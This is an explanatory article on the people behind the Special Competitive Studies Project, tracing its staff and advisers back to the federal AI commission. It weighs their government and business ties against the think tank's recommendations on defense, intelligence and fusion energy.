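# The people of the Special Competitive Studies Project: its board, advisers and staff

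## The staff who came from the federal AI commission

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that makes recommendations to the US government on artificial intelligence (AI), other new technologies and competition with China. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it. Its president is Ylli Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official. SCSP has a staff of a little over forty, a board of four senior advisers, and a much longer list of outside experts that includes former officials, investors and executives. Critics argue that these people's careers and interests shape what SCSP recommends. Many of the staff had already worked together under Schmidt at a federal AI commission.

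### From commission to think tank

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Its 15 members included Schmidt, the chair, and Robert Work, the vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense. Bajraktari ran the staff as executive director. In its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete with China in AI. Its many recommendations included doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026.

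The commission was designed to be temporary, and it closed on October 1, 2021, the date it had announced in advance (Leishman, 2021, *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*). Schmidt announced SCSP four days later. The launch statement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (SCSP, 2021), named Bajraktari as chief executive and listed Tara Rigler, until then NSCAI's head of communications, as the press contact. SCSP was modeled on the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, a privately sponsored study of national problems that Nelson Rockefeller launched in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. Kissinger endorsed SCSP.

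The funder changed, but the work was meant to continue. SCSP (2021) described itself in the small print of an early press release as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Miller (2021) presented the new organization as a successor in the headline *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*, and SCSP likewise presents its work as building on NSCAI's, with a wider range of technologies and concerns. According to AI Today (2025), a custom-published magazine, the team continued because it had worked well together and Washington still needed its expertise. That account is friendly to SCSP and omits who made the decision, but the staff lists support what it says about the team.

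### Who does what at SCSP

SCSP's staff and advisers have quite different jobs. The staff are employees who do the research and writing, run the events and deal with Congress. The Board of Advisors is four senior outsiders: Work, Michèle Flournoy, Nadia Schadlow and Mac Thornberry. The launch statement said they were joining Schmidt "to lead the effort", but SCSP's own account of their first meeting, on October 26, 2021, describes a smaller role. The staff briefed them on draft research plans in six areas (foreign policy, intelligence, defense, economy, society and future technology platforms), and they gave feedback.

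An expert adviser is anyone on a longer list that SCSP publishes, which gives no dates and doesn't separate current advisers from former ones. A panel commissioner sits on one of the private commissions that SCSP has convened, such as its Commission on the Scaling of Fusion Energy (2024–2025). The title is easy to confuse with that of NSCAI's commissioners, who served on a body that Congress had set up. A seat on an SCSP commission carries no public authority, even if the member holds public office.

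The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government posts and the firms, funds and institutes that government policy affects. The term does not in itself imply wrongdoing. Someone who has run a federal office knows things that an outsider doesn't, but may also bring old loyalties or a financial stake. Most revolving-door stories concern individuals, whereas a good part of the federal commission's team moved to SCSP together, following its chairman.

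### Old posts and new

SCSP's *Who We Are* page had 44 staff biographies in August 2026. Twelve of them mentioned NSCAI, not counting Bajraktari's. Jennifer Sheehan is a thirteenth veteran of the commission. Her biography didn't mention it, but NSCAI's *Staff List* includes her in the operations and legal team.

| Name | Post at NSCAI | Post at SCSP, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Gable | Chief of staff | Executive vice president and chief operating officer |
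| Angela Ponmakha | Director of operations | Senior vice president and chief of staff |
| Tara Rigler | Director of strategy, communications and engagement | Vice president, communications |
| Joe Wang | Senior advisor | Vice president, global affairs |
| Michael Lueptow | General counsel | Legal director |
| Brandon Mckee | Director for legislative affairs | Senior director, government affairs |
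| Jenilee Keefe Singer | Director of legislative affairs | Senior director, government affairs |
| Rama Elluru | Director of research and analysis | Senior director, governance and intellectual property |
| Jamie Tomberlin | Operations specialist | Senior director, operations |
| Jennifer Sheehan | Operations and legal team | Senior director, strategic engagements |
| Sarah Johnson | Attorney | Director, strategic partnerships |
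| Ryan Carpenter | Research and analysis team | Special advisor |
| Katie Fiergang (at NSCAI, Katie Stolarczyk) | Research intern, then operations and management analyst | Project coordinator |

Many of these people do much the same job as before. Lueptow is still the lawyer and Rigler still handles the press. Elluru worked on responsible AI and intellectual property at the commission and now works on AI governance and intellectual property. Ponmakha has been promoted one level, to the title Gable held at the commission.

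The commission's full staff list shows, however, that far more of its managers than its analysts, as a share of each group, are now at SCSP. All five members of NSCAI's executive staff (Bajraktari, Gable, Ponmakha, Lueptow and Rigler) are there, as are both of its legislative staff and three of the six people in operations and legal. Only three of the 29 people in research and analysis are there (Wang, Elluru and Carpenter). Management, legal advice, communications and relations with Congress moved more or less whole, so SCSP is more clearly a continuation of the commission in how it is run than in who does its research.

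The staff who came from NSCAI still brought SCSP substantial experience, particularly with Congress. NSCAI had gotten many of its recommendations into defense legislation, and Mckee and Singer were its link to the people who write such bills. Mckee had been on staff in the House of Representatives, and Singer had worked for the House Appropriations Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Lueptow came from the Senate's homeland security committee, where he was chief counsel for homeland security. SCSP has since added Natalie Nicolas, a former Senate Armed Services Committee staff member, to the same government affairs team.

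NSCAI veterans make up under a third of SCSP's staff, but they are concentrated in its senior ranks. Of the 44 people on the August page, 13 are senior directors or higher, and nine of those 13 worked for NSCAI. Only four of the other 31 employees did. Three of the four senior staff who did not work for NSCAI are former CIA officers. The fourth, vice president Ylber Bajraktari (not to be confused with SCSP's president), worked at the Pentagon and the White House.

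A list from 2026 does not reliably show who worked at SCSP in 2021. Some people did not join directly from the commission. For example, Carpenter's most recent post before SCSP was at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Singer has also been an AI policy adviser at the Commerce Department. Others joined from the commission early and have since left. According to *Tech panel pushes ‘new public-private model’ for competition with China*, a Federal News Network story about SCSP's first report, many former commission employees worked at SCSP at the time. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted at least a dozen hires from NSCAI, including Ylli Bajraktari.

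Older staff pages suggest that SCSP once had more people from the commission's research side. An undated page lists Christie Lawrence, a commission researcher, and three of the commission's interns, Ricky Altieri, Shaantam Chawla and Aristotle Vainikos, among SCSP's "current and former" research assistants. In May 2026 the staff page still included two other commission veterans: PJ Maykish, the vice president for strategy, who had led classified research for NSCAI, and Chelsea Holt, a former special assistant at the commission who had become a senior director for marketing. Neither is on the August page. Between May and August the whole staff shrank from some fifty people to 44, while the veterans' share stayed at about three in ten. Both organizations thank the same designer, Lirijon Kadriu, for their logos.

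### Ties older than the commission

For several of these people, NSCAI was the second or third such post. Gable had been director of operations for the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the secretary of defense on technology. Schmidt sat on that board, and recalled in the launch statement that Ash Carter, then defense secretary, had invited him to join it two years before Congress asked him to chair the commission. Gable has therefore worked for three successive bodies in which Schmidt had a leading role or a seat.

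Ponmakha was chief of staff at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, before she became NSCAI's third employee. She and Gable each served as a "designated federal officer", the official responsible for an advisory committee's compliance with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law on open meetings and records.

Ylber Bajraktari came to SCSP without having worked for NSCAI. He spent 13 years at the Defense Department and the White House, where his posts included deputy chief of staff for policy to the secretary of defense and senior director for defense policy and strategy. He then worked at Goldman Sachs as a geopolitical strategist in its Investment Strategy Group before joining SCSP, where he oversees policy on defense and intelligence. Maykish also worked at the Pentagon, on the technology concepts in its "Third Offset" strategy from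 2015 to 2017. After NSCAI, he set up a portfolio on technology competition with China at the National Security Council, then joined SCSP in 2021.

Work was deputy defense secretary when Ylli Bajraktari held a series of jobs under him. Bajraktari then ran the staff of a commission on which Work was vice chair, and now runs a think tank that Work advises. Any test of outside influence has to allow for the possibility that people who have argued over the same problems for a decade may well reach the same conclusions with no money involved.

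Several of the staff who came from NSCAI had worked outside defense before joining it. Elluru was an administrative patent judge whom the Patent and Trademark Office lent to the commission. Rigler's previous job was at the Bureau of Land Management, and Mckee had served in the Department of Labor. Tomberlin's background before NSCAI was in private companies.

### Recruits from the CIA and from outside government

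SCSP's other senior source of staff is the Central Intelligence Agency. Four people on the August page worked there:

- Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the agency and held executive posts, is senior director for intelligence.
- Nandita Balakrishnan, a director on the same team, was a political analyst who wrote on South Asian politics for the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary that goes to the president each morning.
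- David Lin, senior director for future technology platforms, spent 12 years between the CIA and the State Department working on China and technology, including a posting to the US consulate in Shanghai.
- Martijn Rasser is vice president for technology leadership.

Two of the intelligence team's three members came from the CIA, the agency the team focuses on most, so the team knows how intelligence analysts work. The third, Carina Ritcheson, joined from graduate school, which means that nobody on the team has spent a career looking at the CIA from outside.

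Rasser has spent the longest in business of the group. After the CIA he was chief of staff at Muddy Waters Capital, an investment firm, and director of analysis at Kyndi, an AI company. He then directed a technology program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and later became a managing director of Datenna, which sells intelligence on China's economy and technology. He has left all these jobs, and nothing in his biography suggests that he still has a stake in any of the firms. But demand for Datenna's work grows as officials worry more about Chinese technology, so his is the kind of career critics have in mind.

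A few other hires came from organizations with an interest in policy. Ananmay Agarwal, an associate director for defense, came from the Roosevelt Group, a defense lobbying firm, where he specialized in how Congress authorizes and funds programs. David Goodstone, a director for foreign policy, came from Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences, two of Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, and had earlier worked for the Israeli foreign ministry.

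By a rough count, twelve of the 44 people had neither a job nor a degree in defense, intelligence or security before they joined SCSP, about as many as came from NSCAI. Some are in support roles, including a graphic designer, an audiovisual manager and an executive assistant with experience in medical offices. Among those in substantive roles, Caleb Barnes, a nuclear engineer who modeled spent fuel at Virginia Tech, is on the fusion team. Yuna Luzi, a mathematician, leads SCSP's in-house work with generative AI. Veronica Jijon came to the economy team from research on sustainable finance. Most of the twelve are junior, and none is a senior director.

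### Commission staff who went elsewhere

Most of NSCAI's researchers are not at SCSP, partly because some were on loan to the commission, and people on loan usually have a job to go back to. In NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked federal agencies for lending civilian and military personnel, and the staff list includes serving officers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Elluru and Maykish, however, later moved to SCSP despite having been on loan or in the military.

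Some of the other commission staff had a more direct role in policy than anyone at the think tank. Chris McGuire, a director of research at NSCAI, has worked at the State Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, where he crafted and carried out the Biden administration's export controls on semiconductors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* profile. He is now a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, another research director, went from the commission to the White House science office. There she co-chaired the task force on a National AI Research Resource and led the 2023 update of the government's AI research plan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles* profile. She also advised the National Science Foundation on AI before joining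 the Atlantic Council. Both could carry the commission's ideas into government without SCSP, so it is harder to credit SCSP with every later policy that resembles an NSCAI recommendation.

Far fewer people have moved from SCSP's staff back into government. The clear case is Seth Center, who led the writing of NSCAI's final report and was then a senior advisor at SCSP. According to a notice carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the State Department made him deputy envoy when it opened an office for critical and emerging technology, and gave him the task of building the office up. He later became acting special envoy, the title given in Sunnylands' conference biography, *Dr. Seth Center*. No similar appointment of an SCSP staff member in 2025 or 2026 has come to light, but one could easily go unnoticed because SCSP's staff page doesn't record where people go when they leave.

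## The Board of Advisors and the expert advisers

### Who governs SCSP

The four members of the Board of Advisors do not legally govern SCSP, though outsiders sometimes call them its board of directors. The mistake is easy to make because the launch statement promised "a bipartisan board of national security leaders", and Flournoy's entry in the Hoover Institution's *About the Contributors* lists SCSP among the boards on which she serves, alongside large companies.

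The Schmidt family's foundation legally controls SCSP. SCSP's press releases call this parent the Schmidt Innovation Fund, but its formal name is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. It had assets of $1.59 billion in 2024. According to the tax data on ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* page, the fund had two directors that year, Eric and Wendy Schmidt. A third director, Eric Braverman, left in August 2023. None of the four advisers appears in the filings for 2021 to 2024, but SCSP's executives do. In 2024 the fund reported paying $418,971 to Gable and $371,658 to Ponmakha, both under their SCSP titles.

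The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, lists SCSP among the fund's own charitable activities. SCSP existed for only three months of that year and cost $2.05 million. It was the fund's second-largest activity of this kind, after a $10.4 million talent program for teenagers.

SCSP may also have its own directors. In a disclosure form for a House hearing in May 2023, Schmidt (2023) listed SCSP and the fund separately among the charities where he was a director. SCSP's staff page doesn't name any other directors. Either way, the Schmidts direct the foundation that owns SCSP, and the four advisers have no known power to dismiss its president, set its budget or block a report.

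### What the advisers do

The four advisers comment on work in progress. At their first meeting, they commented on draft research plans. Some of the expert advisers joined them for the second, on February 2, 2022. According to SCSP (2022), they discussed technology and democracy, future technology platforms, and rivalry with China. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a consulting firm; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, led a discussion. Schmidt chaired the meeting.

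SCSP said then that the experts would "help develop recommendations", which is a bigger job than giving feedback. Schadlow added that the advisers' mix of private, public and academic expertise would help produce policies that were practical to implement and "more likely to be supported by private sector players". That support can help a technology policy work, but companies tend to support policies that benefit them, so a critic would look for bias here.

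Little else about the board is public. SCSP does not appear to publish how often the board meets, how long its members serve, whether they approve reports, or whether they step aside when a subject involves their own finances.

It is also unclear whether SCSP pays them. A private foundation's return must name its directors and officers, but only the five best-paid of its other employees and the five best-paid of its contractors. In 2021 the fund paid another 41 unnamed contractors more than $50,000 each for professional services, and the form doesn't count those who received less. The fifth-highest-paid contractor received $596,000, so the return shows little more than that none of the four received a larger consulting fee that year.

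### The four senior advisers

**Michèle Flournoy** was under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's top policy official, from 2009 to 2012. She has the most extensive known business ties of the four. In 2017 she co-founded WestExec Advisors with Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, and others. The firm advises companies on national security and geopolitics. It employs many former officials, including Linda Lourie, who worked on research and technology security at the White House science office, and Harry Krejsa, who came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. WestExec does not publish a client list, so much of what outsiders know about its clients comes from the ethics disclosures of people who left it for government.

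Flournoy is also a former adviser to Shield AI, which makes military drones and software that flies aircraft without a pilot. Her Hoover Institution biography, from 2024 at the latest, lists her on the boards of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor; Astra, a rocket company; Amida Technology Solutions, a data company; and America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit technology investment fund. It also lists her on the boards of the aid charity CARE and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank she co-founded and chaired. She may have left some of these boards since. Someone with these positions had a stake in how much the Pentagon spends on technology and which companies it buys from.

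**Nadia Schadlow**, who advises SCSP, was deputy national security adviser for strategy in the first Trump administration. She was the main author of its 2017 National Security Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia at the center of US policy. She reported to H.R. McMaster, the national security adviser, who is now on SCSP's list of experts. SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, was McMaster's chief of staff, according to Bajraktari's SCSP biography.

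Schadlow has since worked mainly at think tanks, and her known business ties are slight. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff* page lists her under Schmidt Futures but gives no post or dates. Users edit that database, so the entry suggests but does not prove that she worked for Schmidt before or alongside her role at SCSP.

**Robert Work** was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, under President Obama and then for about six months under President Trump. He has the closest working history with SCSP's leadership, through the Pentagon and NSCAI. Soon after leaving the Pentagon, he joined the board of Raytheon (now RTX), one of the largest US weapons makers. He has also chaired the board of the U.S. Naval Institute, a nonprofit association and publisher. The Raytheon seat matters more for SCSP's purposes because a director has a duty to shareholders, and Raytheon's main customer is the department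 Work helped run.

**Mac Thornberry**, a Texas Republican, sat in the House of Representatives from 1995 to 2021 and chaired its Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019. The law that created NSCAI let the heads of certain congressional committees choose commissioners, and Thornberry chose Schmidt. Three years later, Schmidt brought Thornberry onto his own board of advisors. Both choices have ordinary explanations. Schmidt had run Google and sat on the Defense Innovation Board, and a former committee chairman is an obvious recruit for a group that hopes to see its ideas in defense bills. Thornberry is also on the Board of Regents of the Potomac Institute, a nonprofit that studies science and technology policy.

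The board is balanced by party. Flournoy and Work held their highest posts under a Democratic president, Schadlow held hers under a Republican one, and Thornberry is a former Republican congressman. Their professional backgrounds are much less varied. All four built their careers on defense and national security, and Flournoy and Work have both been chief executive of CNAS. The board can tell SCSP whether defense experts in both parties would accept an idea. It is less well placed to ask whether competition with China is the right frame for AI policy, since Schadlow helped write the strategy that made it the government's frame.

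### The experts on the long list

SCSP's list of expert advisers is nearly three times as long as it was in early 2022. It had 31 names in February 2022, 70 in March 2025 and 86 in August 2026. These are bare names, without titles or employers, so it takes some inference to match the commoner ones to a person. The better-known advisers come from a handful of backgrounds:

| Background | Examples on the August 2026 list |
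|---|---|
| Intelligence | David Cohen and Michael Morell, former deputy directors of the CIA; Alex Younger, former head of Britain's MI6; Jeremy Fleming, former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency |
| Military | Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, successive heads of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center; Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general |
| Investment and business | Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Reid Hoffman; Ted Schlein, a cybersecurity investor; Raj Shah, a defense technology investor |
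| Universities | Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford; Gina Neff, a sociologist of technology; Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon |
| Diplomacy | Wendy Sherman, former deputy secretary of state; Mircea Geoana, former deputy secretary general of NATO |
| Congress | Heidi Heitkamp, former senator from North Dakota; James Langevin, former congressman from Rhode Island |

Former intelligence officials are unusually well represented. At least a dozen people on the list held senior posts in American or British agencies, which fits with the number of former CIA officers on SCSP's staff. None of the well-known people on the list comes from a labor union or a civil liberties group.

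Several advisers belong in more than one row. Shah ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit before co-founding Shield Capital, a fund that invests in the kind of companies the unit buys from. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a widely read series of essays in 2024 about the race to build superhuman AI, and then started an investment fund based on the same outlook. The investors' interests also overlap with those of the senior advisers. Horowitz's firm was an early backer of Shield AI, the drone company that Flournoy advised.

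The expertise of advisers like Horowitz and Shah is hard to separate from their financial interests. They know why start-ups struggle to sell to the Pentagon because they have invested in start-ups that are trying to. An academic such as Brynjolfsson may have outside interests too, but his standing doesn't depend on a particular procurement rule. It would help to know which advisers worked on which recommendations, but the list doesn't include that.

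The list also includes people from both parties. Condoleezza Rice and Michael Chertoff served in George W. Bush's cabinet, and Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser under Trump. Sherman and Cohen served under Joe Biden. Both former members of Congress are Democrats, though Thornberry, a Republican, offsets that somewhat. The twenty people added between March 2025 and August 2026 include several Biden officials and two people from Trump's first administration: Andrei Iancu, who ran the Patent and Trademark Office, and Nazak Nikakhtar, who worked on trade and export controls at the Commerce Department.

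### Commissioners who became advisers

Five of NSCAI's 15 commissioners are on the August 2026 list: Horvitz; Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission; Chris Darby, who ran In-Q-Tel, the investment fund the CIA set up; José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University; and Andrew Moore, who led AI at Google's cloud business. Schmidt is chair and Work is on the Board of Advisors, so seven of the 15 have a formal connection to SCSP. An eighth commissioner, Gilman Louie, was on the list in February 2022.

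The commission's members have therefore stayed together less than its managers have. Two of the most prominent business figures on the commission, Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon, do not appear on any of SCSP's lists from 2022, 2025 or 2026. The advisers include a current Microsoft executive, Horvitz, and several former Google executives, including Moore and Jonathan Rosenberg.

### Before, during or after government

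Because the long list mixes current and former advisers, a name can stay on it indefinitely. Vincent Stewart, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, died in 2023 and is still listed. The list also omits some former advisers. Louie and Greg Grant were on it in 2022 but no longer are. Hal Brands, a historian, was listed in 2022, absent in March 2025 and back by August 2026. One undated version has only 43 names, although the staff biographies on the same page are more recent than those of March 2025. A name on the list shows that SCSP has at some point counted that person as an adviser, but not whether the person gave advice before, during or after a spell in public office.

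Dated versions of SCSP's list help show when a few of the advisers joined. Alan Estevez ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, from 2022 until January 2025. Ely Ratner was the Pentagon's assistant secretary for Indo-Pacific security from 2021 until the same month, when Cohen also left the CIA. None of the three was on the March 2025 list, and all were on it by August 2026. They most likely joined after leaving office. If so, SCSP gained people who had made the policies it writes about, but their listing is not evidence that it influenced those policies at the time.

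In February 2022, Lynne Parker was running the White House's National AI Initiative Office and wasn't among SCSP's 31 experts. She left that job in August 2022. By March 2025 she was on the list, but by then she was back in the White House as principal deputy director of its science office. She probably became an adviser between the two jobs. Because the list keeps former advisers, it doesn't show whether she had stopped by the time she returned to government. The difference matters because a former adviser would bring her experience to the White House, but a serving official who also advised a private group would raise questions about whose interests she was representing.

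Nate Fick moved in the opposite direction. He was on the list in February 2022, and that September he became the State Department's first ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy. He is the clearest example here of an SCSP adviser taking a senior government post. But SCSP was four months old when it published that list, and Fick had already led CNAS and then a cybersecurity company. Flournoy and Work ran CNAS after him, and Ratner was its director of studies before he joined the Biden administration. Anyone tracing how these people met, or how they got their government jobs, would have to look at CNAS at least as closely as at SCSP.

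## Where careers and recommendations meet

SCSP's reports usually name the people who wrote and advised on them, so readers can connect some of these careers to particular proposals. The connection is clearest in defense, where SCSP's president and some of the people around him had worked on an earlier version of the same strategy at the Pentagon.

### Defense: from the Third Offset to Offset-X

An "offset" strategy uses one kind of military strength to make up for a rival's advantage in another, usually numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces. From the mid-1970s it relied on stealth and precision-guided weapons for the same purpose. The Third Offset, which Robert Work led as deputy defense secretary, was an attempt to develop a similar strategy against China and Russia.

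In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work described three problems. Most American combat power sits in the United States, so a country attacking close to its own borders would start with more forces in place. China and Russia had nearly caught up in "battle networks", the linked sensors, command systems, weapons and supply lines that let a military hit distant targets precisely. Both had also spent heavily on ways to break American networks with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons.

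His answer was to put AI and autonomous systems into the US networks. He named five areas to work on: machines that learn, machines that help people make decisions, tools that give one soldier the power of the whole network, combat teams of people and machines, and networked autonomous weapons.

According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), Work wanted new ways of organizing and fighting as well as new technology, and he wanted Washington to treat China and Russia as competitors rather than potential partners. He set up two groups inside the Pentagon, the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel and the so-called Breakfast Club, to find promising ideas and win support for them. The RAND history judges that this succeeded in changing minds, since the 2018 National Defense Strategy took up many of the same ideas. In 2021 it was too early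 to say whether the effort had offset any Chinese or Russian weapons. No one can prove that the first two offsets worked either, because the Soviet bloc never launched the invasion they were meant to defeat.

SCSP viewed that history more favorably. According to a note in its *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022), the name "Offset-X" refers to the three earlier strategies, which the United States had pursued "with great results". The staff chose X over "Fourth Offset" to signal that their list was partial and would need updating. They also wanted it to be the framework for the next annual defense policy bill.

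Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Offset-X*, turned the idea into a fuller plan. They start from the way China's military expects to win, which is to cut the links between American sensors, commanders and weapons so that the force stops working as a whole. Their remedy is a force of small, dispersed units that share information across a network but can carry on fighting when it fails. The plan has ten parts. Four became its core:

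- operating in dispersed, networked units
- leading the world in teaming people with machines
- updating military software faster than an opponent can
- making communications, sensing, attack and supply hard to knock out

The other six are to undermine Chinese censorship, disrupt Chinese command systems, counter enemy autonomous weapons, make allied forces easier to work with, bring companies and investors into closer partnership with government, and reform war planning.

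Much of this is recognizably Work's program. Human-machine teaming is almost unchanged, and resilience addresses his worry about attacks on networks. Both plans would also shift risk from people and expensive equipment to cheap machines. The bigger changes are the campaign against censorship, the attention to software updates, and a narrower focus on China and a possible war over Taiwan.

The people overlap too. Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari* biography credits SCSP's president with being "instrumental in planning and executing" the Third Offset during his three years under Work. He drew the connection himself in Manea's *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025). He said an Offset-X strategy should put the technologies of the Third Offset into use quickly and at scale rather than look for the next technological revolution, because those technologies "are still the defining technologies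 of this era".

The 2023 report also lists a Greg Grant among its seven authors. He is probably the Greg Grant who was Work's special assistant and helped him develop the Third Offset. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Work's former assistant said that Project Maven, which brought AI to troops in the field, was probably the best example of an idea that Work's panel had found and pushed. Jack Shanahan, who ran Maven, and Christine Fox, who preceded Work as acting deputy secretary, advised on all three of SCSP's Offset-X reports. SCSP quoted Fox in its press release on the lessons of the three past offsets.

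The link from the Third Offset to Offset-X is documented, in Bajraktari's case by his own account, but there is no such record of Work's personal part in the drafting. The 2023 report lists him with Flournoy, Schadlow and Thornberry under SCSP's leadership, not as an author. According to its disclaimer, the staff prepared the report, and it is not a consensus of everyone who helped.

Some of the resemblance may also come from views that were already widely shared. Lynch and colleagues write that the national security establishment already broadly agreed on how to counter an attack on Taiwan. If the 2018 strategy had absorbed Work's ideas, almost anyone writing about defense in 2022 would have started from them. Some of the 66 or so outsiders whom SCSP thanks for contributing knew about China's missiles independently of SCSP. They include Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief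 in 2025, and David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst who had briefed senators on America's declining military edge.

Some of the proposals would suit companies that SCSP's advisers have had ties to. Offset-X calls for more munitions, layered missile defense and swarms of drones. Raytheon, which Work has had ties to, sells missiles and missile defenses, and Shield AI, a former client of Flournoy's, makes drones. This is an inference from what the firms sell, and nothing in the report shows that either adviser asked for these items.

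In its footnotes, the report cites NASA and a web page from Booz Allen Hamilton, on whose board Flournoy has served, to show that better command systems are already in development. It cites a sponsored article by Lockheed Martin to support the case that missile defense needs more autonomy. These are two of more than 220 notes, most of which cite government documents, research institutes and the press, so they are a lapse in sourcing more than a sign that contractors wrote the report.

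Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025), in *Offset-X Evolved*, went considerably further. They asked for:

- an innovation budget of at least 1% of defense spending, which would have been more than $8 billion a year at 2025 levels
- a Joint Warfare and Innovation Command to tie together new concepts, purchases and the design of the force
- a US Digital Command, which would take over the work of Cyber Command and add electronic warfare and influence operations
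- a Digital Warfare Corps to staff it, in effect a new branch of the military

Only two of the 2023 authors, Luke Vannurden and Ylber Bajraktari, worked on the new version. James Ryseff, an outside contributor in 2023, was now a director at SCSP, and another author, Dennis Mayes, was there as an Air Force fellow. The senior advisers included Ely Ratner, who had left the Pentagon only that January. The innovation budget is the proposal with the most obvious private beneficiaries, because Schmidt and Bajraktari say in their opening letter that the military should stop trying to build most of its capabilities itself and get better at using what outsiders invent. Work made much the same point in 2017, when he said the commercial sector was driving the relevant technologies.

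### Intelligence: public data and machine analysis

The intelligence proposals are harder to attribute to particular people. SCSP's intelligence panel published its main early report, *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, in 2022. Chip Usher, a CIA veteran with relevant experience, now runs the intelligence team, but that doesn't mean he wrote the report.

The defense team drew on some of the panel's thinking. Lynch and colleagues cite the 2022 report in a rather aggressive passage on information warfare. They write that the United States should weaken rival governments' control over what their people can read, plant narratives among enemy leaders that sap the will to fight, and slow the spread of hostile misinformation.

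Their own section on intelligence is more technical. It recommends greater use of open-source intelligence (publicly or commercially available information) and of constellations of very small satellites and drones that gather intelligence autonomously. Software would search the combined data for anomalies and give early warning of an attack. Machine learning would filter and rank the material for analysts, who have far more than they can read.

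SCSP has also funded work of this kind outside government, including through a grant to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, for its Critical Technology Tracker. The tracker came out in March 2023 and compares countries' research in important technologies. That November the two organizations started a joint project on AI, human-machine teaming and the future of intelligence analysis.

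The subjects closely match the backgrounds of SCSP's former CIA officers, and Martijn Rasser's old employer, Datenna, could expect more business if governments took the advice on open-source intelligence. This is only circumstantial evidence that careers shaped the recommendations, because a former analyst who had never worked for a vendor could easily recommend the same thing after seeing how much public information the agencies leave unused.

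### Fusion: companies at the table

In fusion, people with a direct commercial interest were formal members of the body that made the recommendations. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and no company yet sells electricity from it. In the fall of 2023, SCSP announced a commission on how to scale up fusion. It named the co-chairs in July 2024 and held the first meeting that September.

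The membership, according to SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Announces Final Two Commissioners Joining Fusion Commission* (2024), was three co-chairs and ten commissioners:

| Member | Post when appointed | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell, co-chair | Democratic senator from Washington State | Led passage of the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Jim Risch, co-chair | Republican senator from Idaho | Senate energy and foreign relations committees |
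| Ylli Bajraktari, co-chair | President of SCSP | Executive director of NSCAI |
| Kimberly Budil | Director, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Ran the laboratory's nuclear deterrence programs |
| Steven Cowley | Director, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | Chief executive, UK Atomic Energy Authority |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Fusion research at MIT |
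| David Kirtley | Chief executive, Helion Energy | Aerospace engineering |
| Rachel Slaybaugh | Partner, DCVC, a venture capital firm | Ran a nuclear fission program at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's research agency |
| Paul Dabbar | Chief executive, Bohr Quantum Technology | Under secretary for science, Energy Department |
| Mark Menezes | President, United States Energy Association | Deputy secretary of energy |
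| Manu Asthana | Chief executive, PJM Interconnection, a grid operator | Electricity retail and trading |
| Mike Kuiken | Visiting fellow, Hoover Institution | National security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer |
| Luke Murry | Head of government affairs, Marvell Technology, a chip company | National security adviser to Speaker Kevin McCarthy |

Half of the ten commissioners had held Energy Department posts or were running laboratories that the department funds. Kuiken was already an SCSP adviser, according to SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Announces Four Additional Commissioners Joining Fusion Commission* (2024). Asthana was the closest to a customer, since PJM runs the grid for 65 million people. The commissioners knew the subject very well, but no member was obviously responsible for asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

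The commission's preliminary report, SCSP's *Fusion Power*, proposed a National Fusion Goal and a three-part strategy for leading the field within a decade. The final report, *Fusion Forward*, came out on October 9, 2025. It recommended that the government put $10 billion into the sector and build several demonstration power plants, according to *Bipartisan panel calls on US to inject $10B into fusion power* (Camacho, Marshall and Portuondo, 2025).

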